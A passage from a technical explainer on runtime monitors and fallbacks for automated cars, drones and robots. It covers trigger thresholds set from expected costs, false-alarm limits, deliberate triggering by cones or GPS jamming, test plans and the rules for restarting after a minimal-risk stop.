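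The main advantage is that safety no longer depends on a perfect connection. Mobile networks can fail for reasons outside the car maker's control, and adding a second network does not remove that risk. A dropped connection would still end the trip, but the car would have a way to stop.

The drawback is that remote drivers could no longer help everywhere the software fails. The onboard system would need to understand a construction site well enough to stop safely in it, and Brettin and colleagues concede that this makes it a level 4 system. They have not built or tested such a system. One of them works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars.

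The paper also reviews a simpler proposal, which is to keep a clear corridor ahead of the car that is long enough to brake in. At 20 m/s, the corridor must be 35 metres long on a dry road and 110 metres on ice. The corridor protects people in front of the car but does nothing about the vehicle behind, which was the danger in the earlier simulation of straight-line braking.

A German regulation from July 2025 already requires remotely driven cars to have a function for minimal risk manoeuvres, but it does not specify the function's design. A more specific BSI guide calls for enough onboard self-driving ability to carry out the manoeuvre when the connection fails.

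The rule can also apply to whole tasks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a high-level command would leave the vehicle able to finish its mission, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A drone could use a similar check before accepting an extra target downwind, to avoid having to turn back halfway.

### What can invalidate the proof

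The most common problem is a wrong model. Suppose the monitor assumes that the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the road allows only 6. If the fallback begins 35 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The usual solution is to prove safety for a range of decelerations. For a range of 5 to 9, the fallback has to begin 50 metres from the obstacle. On most roads that is earlier than necessary, so a wide range makes the car safer but less useful.

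Hobbs and colleagues point out that predictions become less accurate as the recovery gets longer. Designers can limit this by choosing a safe state that is quick to reach, or by verifying a larger set *B* in advance so the recovery enters it sooner. Any remaining error affects the guarantee in the same way as errors in a guaranteed safe AI system's world model.

A proof also fails if a fault it leaves out disables the backup. If the car loses half its braking power, its stopping distance on a dry road rises from 35 metres to 60. To be able to stop safely after that fault, the car has to keep 60 metres clear even while its brakes work normally. A second copy of the software may not help, because copies can share the same design error (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). Backups that use different methods or sensors are less likely to fail together.

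The monitor can also fail. If the navigation unit is faulty, Auto GCAS could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore checks the systems it depends on and does not start a recovery if one of them has failed. This is reasonable when a conscious pilot is on board, but a vehicle without one needs another fallback.

People are harder to allow for because they move. The car takes three seconds to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road. If a pedestrian can walk at up to 2 m/s, anyone within 6 metres of the car's path and less than 35 metres ahead could be in front of it before it stops. On a busy street, that might include everyone on the pavement. At 5 m/s, the car stops in about 4 metres, and the pedestrian can cover little more than 2 metres in that time. Driving slowly near people is therefore the most dependable solution. The alternative is to assume that pedestrians will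 not suddenly step into the road, but then the proof does not cover those who do.

The amount of computation required limits all these methods. If each variable could take only ten values, a table for the car's speed and distance would need 100 entries, while one for the 16 variables of a single simulated F-16 would need 10 million billion. Simulating only the current recovery takes much less computation, but it can still be too slow. Mehmood and colleagues' laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose new actions every two seconds. Fifteen processors in parallel could do it in just over one second.

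When a check takes too long, the black-box design falls back on its stored plan. Könighofer and colleagues describe another method that calculates the safety of upcoming actions while an agent runs, with no limit on how long the calculation may take. This method suits only agents that can safely wait for the answer. A robot standing in a warehouse may be able to wait, but a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 metres in half a second.

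## Setting the trigger, testing the fallback and leaving the safe state

A runtime monitor can rarely confirm that something is wrong. It has to either trigger a fallback or hold off based on suspicious readings, and the fallback has drawbacks of its own.

### A threshold from two costs

Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *F* the cost of the fallback, and *M* the harm from continuing with a real fault. Starting the fallback costs *F* whether or not the fault is real. Continuing costs *pM* on average. The system should therefore start the fallback when *F* is less than *pM*, which means

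*p* > *F*/*M*.

Suppose *M*, the harm from driving on with a fault, is 100 units. If stopping on a quiet street does 1 unit of harm, an automated car should stop there once the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. If stopping in a motorway lane does 20 units of harm, the threshold there is 20%. If a reading suggests a 5% chance of a fault, the car should stop on the street but not on the motorway. *M* can also change with the context. If driving on with the fault at motorway speed would do 400 units of harm, the motorway threshold would fall to 5%.

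Weather forecasters use the same rule to decide when to protect against bad weather. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits it to Thompson and Brier (1955). The rule minimises average cost over many decisions, but Carter notes that someone with too little capital to survive a run of losses should take precautions more often than it suggests. A small robotaxi company that one serious accident would ruin is in a similar position.

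The rule holds only if the fallback prevents all the harm. If a real fault still does harm *R* after the fallback, the threshold becomes *F*/(*M* − *R*). With *R* = 50, the motorway threshold doubles to 40%. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) applies this version to de-icing crews, dividing the cost of sending a crew by the loss the crew can avoid. If *F* is greater than the harm the fallback prevents, the threshold is above 100% and the system should never use that fallback.

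The rule also ignores the option of waiting for more evidence. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, consider an organiser who can cancel Saturday's event cheaply on Thursday, or wait for Friday's better forecast and perhaps pay a higher fee. The average cost of waiting is

*p*′*C*₁ + (1 − *p*′)*p̂L*.

Here *p*′ is the chance that Friday's forecast will lead to cancellation, *C*₁ is Friday's fee, *p̂* is the chance of bad weather if the event goes ahead, and *L* is the resulting loss. The organiser should cancel on Thursday only if Thursday's fee is lower than this total. On real temperature forecasts, the method generally led to better decisions than simpler rules did, though not at every setting.

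Suppose the car on the motorway has a 30% chance of a fault, and a second check takes half a second. In 100 such cases, 30 faults are real. The check confirms 28 of them and wrongly confirms 7 of the 70 false alarms. Stopping after the check does 25 units of harm instead of 20, because the car has less room, and a missed fault does 100. The 35 stops and two missed faults do 35 × 25 + 2 × 100 = 1,075 units of harm, or about 11 per case, compared with 20 for stopping immediately. Waiting is better unless a real fault would do more than about 31 units of harm during that half-second.

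False alarms can also make a person who has to carry out the fallback, such as a remote operator, more likely to ignore a real alarm. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) models people who obey fewer warnings as false alarms become more common, which changes the best threshold for issuing a warning.

### How many false alarms a robot can afford

When real faults are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can cost more than the monitor saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this with simulated robot arms, controlled by AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The fallback was to stop, reset and try the task again. A monitor breaks even when its false-alarm rate, as a share of the attempts that would have succeeded, equals

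(failure rate × share caught × saving per catch) ÷ (success rate × cost per false alarm).

In one set of tests, 13.7% of attempts failed, all by running out of time. Catching a failure early saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 because it threw away a good attempt. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress. In 1,000 attempts, it would catch about 121 failures, saving the equivalent of 11 resets, and raise about 63 false alarms, wasting the equivalent of 78.

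The highest acceptable false-alarm rate for that monitor was only 1%. The researchers had set the monitor to produce a rate of 5%, and on new attempts the rate was 7.25%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the start, the limit would have been only 2.0 to 3.3%, depending on the AI model and when the false alarms occurred.

These limits are so strict because the failures only wasted time. If a failure could injure someone, each one caught would prevent far more harm, and the robot could tolerate many more false alarms. A fallback with less overhead also helps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the same alarms to trigger a scripted recovery in which the arm pauses, releases what it is holding and backs away. This cut the monitors' overhead by a factor of 3 to 13, although in the main tests no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

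### Graded responses, delays and exit thresholds

A system can respond to weak evidence with a milder action than a full stop. Suppose slowing down on the motorway causes 2 units of harm and prevents 50 of the 100 units that a real fault would cause. The car should slow down when *p* exceeds 2/50, or 4%. Stopping completely causes another 18 units of harm and prevents the other 50, so the car should stop only when *p* exceeds 18/50, or 36%. When stopping was the only option, the threshold was 20%. Adding a milder response therefore lets the car act earlier and stop less often.

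*Assured autonomy* (2025) describes restrictions that tighten in stages. Crossing a hard limit narrows the range of actions a system may take, and repeated crossings switch it to a more cautious policy. If the risk stays high, a person has to approve each commitment.

The response can also depend on how reliable the alarm is. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether AI software agents are stuck in loops. A strict setting suits an automatic reset because it raised no false alarms, though it caught only 11.3% of failures. A looser setting caught 85.2%, but about one alarm in seven was false, so it suits an alert to a person.

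A short delay can prevent a brief disturbance from starting a fallback. PX4 uses two delays when a drone loses its pilot's control signal. The first, before the autopilot treats the link as lost, must be short because the drone keeps following the pilot's last commands during this delay. The second is the adjustable hover described earlier, which also gives the signal time to return. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, a guide to an earlier version, suggests that this hover might be longer on long-range flights, where brief dropouts are more likely. Most of the delay therefore happens while the drone is hovering, when waiting does little harm.

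Delays matter even more in systems with many sensors. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers 100,000 sensor channels checked once a second, or 8.64 billion checks a day. To keep false alerts to one every ten days, the monitor would have to ignore readings less than about 6.8 standard deviations from normal, so it could miss faults that develop slowly. If it waited for three abnormal readings in a row, the threshold could drop to about 3.7 standard deviations, provided the errors in successive readings were independent. They are not independent when the sensor has failed, as on STS-51-F, so one of the readings should come from a different sensor. For immediate dangers, the design keeps hard limits that trigger immediately.

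Some failures happen while the monitor is gathering enough evidence to trigger the fallback. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulates a system whose failure rate suddenly rises from 2% of tasks. When the rate rose to 20%, the monitor detected the change in every run, after 55 tasks on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor detected the change in only 45% of runs, after an average of 490 tasks in those runs. Switching to the fallback after the rise to 20% cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But the system then used the fallback for about 945 tasks, so switching was worthwhile only if using the fallback for one task was less than about a fifth as bad as a failure.

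Monitors that predict trouble involve a similar trade-off. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, a monitor that looked one step ahead wrongly rejected 1% of good plans, while one that looked six steps ahead rejected 11%. But the one-step monitor reacted too late when a mission was becoming impossible. Looking four steps ahead gave the best compromise.

A system also needs a different threshold for leaving a fallback than for entering it. If the car slows down whenever the probability of a fault is above 4% and speeds up whenever it is below, an estimate that wavers between 3% and 5% makes the car change speed repeatedly. The designers could instead let it speed up only after the estimate has stayed below 1% for 30 seconds. The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the normal noise in the estimate. With this rule, the car sometimes drives slowly for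 longer than necessary. A Simplex design needs a similar gap between the condition for switching to the backup controller and the condition for returning control to the main one.

### When someone triggers the fallback on purpose

Anyone who can produce the signal that starts a fallback can use it to disable the system. In 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco, doing so dozens of times in a few months. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes one car that turned on its flashing lights and stayed where it was. A car disabled this way would normally remain there until someone removed the cone. Taylor (2023) reports in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group also posted a video demonstrating the method.

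The companies did not explain why a cone stopped their cars. A car with an unknown object on its bonnet may be right to stop, because the object could block a sensor or fall into traffic. But the activists needed no technical skill to trigger this stop, and the cars could not clear the fault themselves.

Jamming drowns out a drone's satellite navigation signals with noise, so the drone loses its position fix and starts a fallback. Spoofing sends false signals that the receiver accepts as real, so the drone may detect no fault and fly to the wrong place.

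At a light show in Hong Kong in October 2018, jamming brought down 46 of 100 drones. McCarthy, Zheng and Tsang report in *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* that a tourism official said the drones had technology to guide them back to their take-off point, but many dropped. A normal return needs a position fix, so the jamming probably disabled the planned fallback along with normal flight.

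In May 2026 Lithuania said that Russia was using spoofing to push Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania had counted 36 spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025. A stray drone had hit a Latvian oil depot earlier in May.

A predictable fallback can help an attacker. *Tractor beam* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2019) describes how engineers in South Korea studied the ways different drones respond to poor satellite signals, then used false signals to steer four consumer models. They wanted to lead dangerous drones away from people. Jamming would be less useful near an airport, because a drone that responds by hovering in place can halt flights for at least 30 to 40 minutes.

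Designers who expect someone to trigger the fallback deliberately should use the value of *F* for the worst place where that could happen, since an attacker can choose the moment. They can also use several defences, each of which has drawbacks.

| Defence | Cost |
|---|---|
| Compare satellite positions with cameras and terrain maps | Extra equipment, and poor results in fog or over open water |
| Use antennas that filter out false signals | High price |
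| Wait for a second sign of trouble | Slower response to real faults |
| Let remote staff inspect the system and clear a false alarm | More staff, and a network link that can fail or come under attack |
| Require a key or password to stop the system | Bystanders and firefighters cannot stop it in an emergency |
| Choose a milder fallback | Less protection when the fault is real |

Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa* quotes Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, who sees filtering antennas as the long-term answer to jamming and spoofing. The antennas are expensive now, but he expects prices to fall. For robots that work near people, the emergency stop should stay open to everyone, because an occasional prank does less harm than an injury nobody could prevent. It makes more sense to restrict who can restart the robot.

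### Testing the fallback

A test plan should start from the designers' own list of faults and contexts and then try to defeat the fallback. It needs five kinds of test:

1. **Every fault in every context.** Inject each listed fault in each listed context, and run the same contexts without faults to count false alarms.
2. **Degraded starts.** Begin with a low battery, a wet road or a sensor that has already failed.
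3. **A failed fallback.** Block the hard shoulder, disable the backup controller or drop the connection halfway through.
4. **Lost shared services.** Cut the power, the network and the remote staff in turn, and see what stops working.
5. **Many units together.** Trigger the fallback across a whole group, with the smallest number of staff who would ever be on duty.

Random sampling cannot replace the first kind of test. *Conformance as a Distribution* gives the example of a system that is allowed to fail in at most 5% of cases but fails 15% of the time in a situation that makes up 1% of its work. The overall failure rate is only about 2%, so an audit of 1,600 random cases passes the system almost every time. Auditors would need 312 cases from that situation to check it properly. Collecting that many would take about 31,200 random tests, but only 312 if they created the situation deliberately.

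Even a perfect test record supports only a limited claim. If a fallback works in all of *n* independent tests, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To claim a rate below one in 1,000, they therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Numbers like that usually require simulation. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of their simulation every few steps, then returned to each saved moment and tried different responses. They first checked that replays reproduced the original movement, and all 3,000 did. In a separate check, they found an error in the simulated camera images, corrected it and reran the affected tests.

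This method tests the alarm and the response together. In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 contained a point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. Adding the scripted recovery as an option raised that to 34. In another set of 87 failures, continuing could have recovered 51, but the scripted recovery only 41. The monitors passed on standard measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but stopping and resetting on their alarms did not clearly take less time than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. A tester who measured only the monitor's accuracy would have approved fallbacks that made the robots slower.

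The test for shared services should cover each mode of operation, because a service can matter more in one than in another. Brettin and colleagues point out that automated driving and remote driving may use the same connection, but that it is far more critical to remote driving. Copies of hardware, like copies of software, can share a weakness. Kröger and Brettin cite the nuclear industry, which found that very reliable emergency power also requires diesel generators of different designs.

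Testing units as a group can reveal failures that don't appear when each is tested alone. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defences ignore false position shifts of up to 10 metres because shifts that small look like ordinary satellite error. Ignoring them is often safe for a drone flying alone, but drones in a swarm react to their neighbours, so a small error in one drone can cause collisions among the others.

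A crash is an obvious failure, but a test should also count as failed if the system:

- ends in a state that is not acceptable in that context, even if nothing hits it;
- breaks a limit in its containment objective on the way, or takes longer than the design allows;
- succeeds only because a tester stepped in or the traffic happened to leave a gap;
- leaves the safe state without permission; or
- leaves too little evidence to show what happened.

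The tests without faults should have their own limit on false alarms, based on how serious the consequences of a false alarm would be in that context. Testers should report results for each context separately, so that hundreds of easy successes cannot offset repeated failures in a tunnel.

### Leaving the safe state

A system that has stopped safely can still cause an accident when it starts again. Kröger and Brettin compare the rules on who may let an automated car leave its minimal risk condition.

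| Rule | Who may let the car leave |
|---|---|
| EU regulation | The car after a self-check, an operator on board or at a distance, or both |
| ISO 23793-1 | Always requires a person's involvement |
| German regulation | A remote operator, who checks and accepts a manoeuvre that the car proposes, or suggests another if the car asks |
| Swiss regulation | A remote operator, who checks and accepts a proposed manoeuvre, but only a driver at the scene may move a car that cannot move itself |

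The EU wording would let a car restart based on its own checks, but the ISO standard would not. The ISO rule is better after a fault, because a damaged system's self-checks may also be wrong. After a stop for heavy rain, a self-check may be enough if an independent source confirms that the rain has ended.

The operator has three options: return the car to traffic, leave it where it is, or move it slowly to a better place, which Kröger and Brettin call "limping". Moving the car can make matters worse, because the connection may drop halfway, a damaged car may swerve into the next lane, or other drivers may not expect a car to move after it has stood still for some time.

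The earlier expected-harm calculation also applies here. Suppose help is 20 minutes away and limping to the next exit carries a 0.005 chance of a collision. At the same invented rates as before, the risk of waiting is 0.02 in a motorway lane and 0.002 on the hard shoulder, so the car should move if it is in the lane and stay if it is on the shoulder. The operator has to repeat the comparison if the traffic changes or help is delayed.

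Operators have to make this judgement under poor conditions. They may be watching several vehicles, and an emergency can come suddenly after hours of monotony. Most of their information comes from the stopped car's sensors, which may be faulty. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely, at least until operators gain experience. They also note the paradox of giving a person the hardest decisions when automation was meant to reduce human error.

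As a remedy, they propose that the car do more of its own health check and work out how to leave, which they consider technically feasible but demanding. They developed flow charts for only five causes of a stop and considered only privately used cars. A fleet operator would also have to decide the order in which cars restart, because a hard shoulder may not have room for all of them.

Any system should be allowed to restart only when four conditions are met. First, someone has found the cause of the problem and confirmed that it is gone, using evidence that does not come only from the suspect component. Second, the way out is clear. Third, a working fallback is available again in case the restart fails. Fourth, a named person or an independent controller has the authority to approve or refuse the move. If the first condition cannot be met but staying is dangerous, the system should move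 only as far as the nearest acceptable place.

### Questions for an assessor

- **What does a false alarm cost in the worst place it could happen?** This exposes a threshold that suits a quiet street but stops cars in a motorway lane.
- **Which independent measurement confirms the trigger?** This exposes a fallback that one bad sensor can start, as on STS-51-F, or that a false altitude can start too early, as on Schiaparelli.
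- **Does the fallback need the service whose loss triggers it?** This exposes a remotely driven car that needs its connection in order to stop safely.
- **What could a stranger do to trigger it, and who could clear the alarm?** This exposes a car that a traffic cone can disable.
- **Where does the system end up if the fallback fails halfway?** This exposes plans like the one for burning lorry shuttles in 1996, which left a train deep inside the Channel Tunnel.
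- **How many tests covered the rarest context on the list?** This exposes a good average that hides a dangerous situation.
- **What happens if every unit stops at once?** This exposes the overloaded staff and blocked roads of the robotaxi outages.
- **Who may restart the system, and on what evidence?** This exposes a machine that moves off with its fault still present, or one that nobody has the authority to move out of danger.
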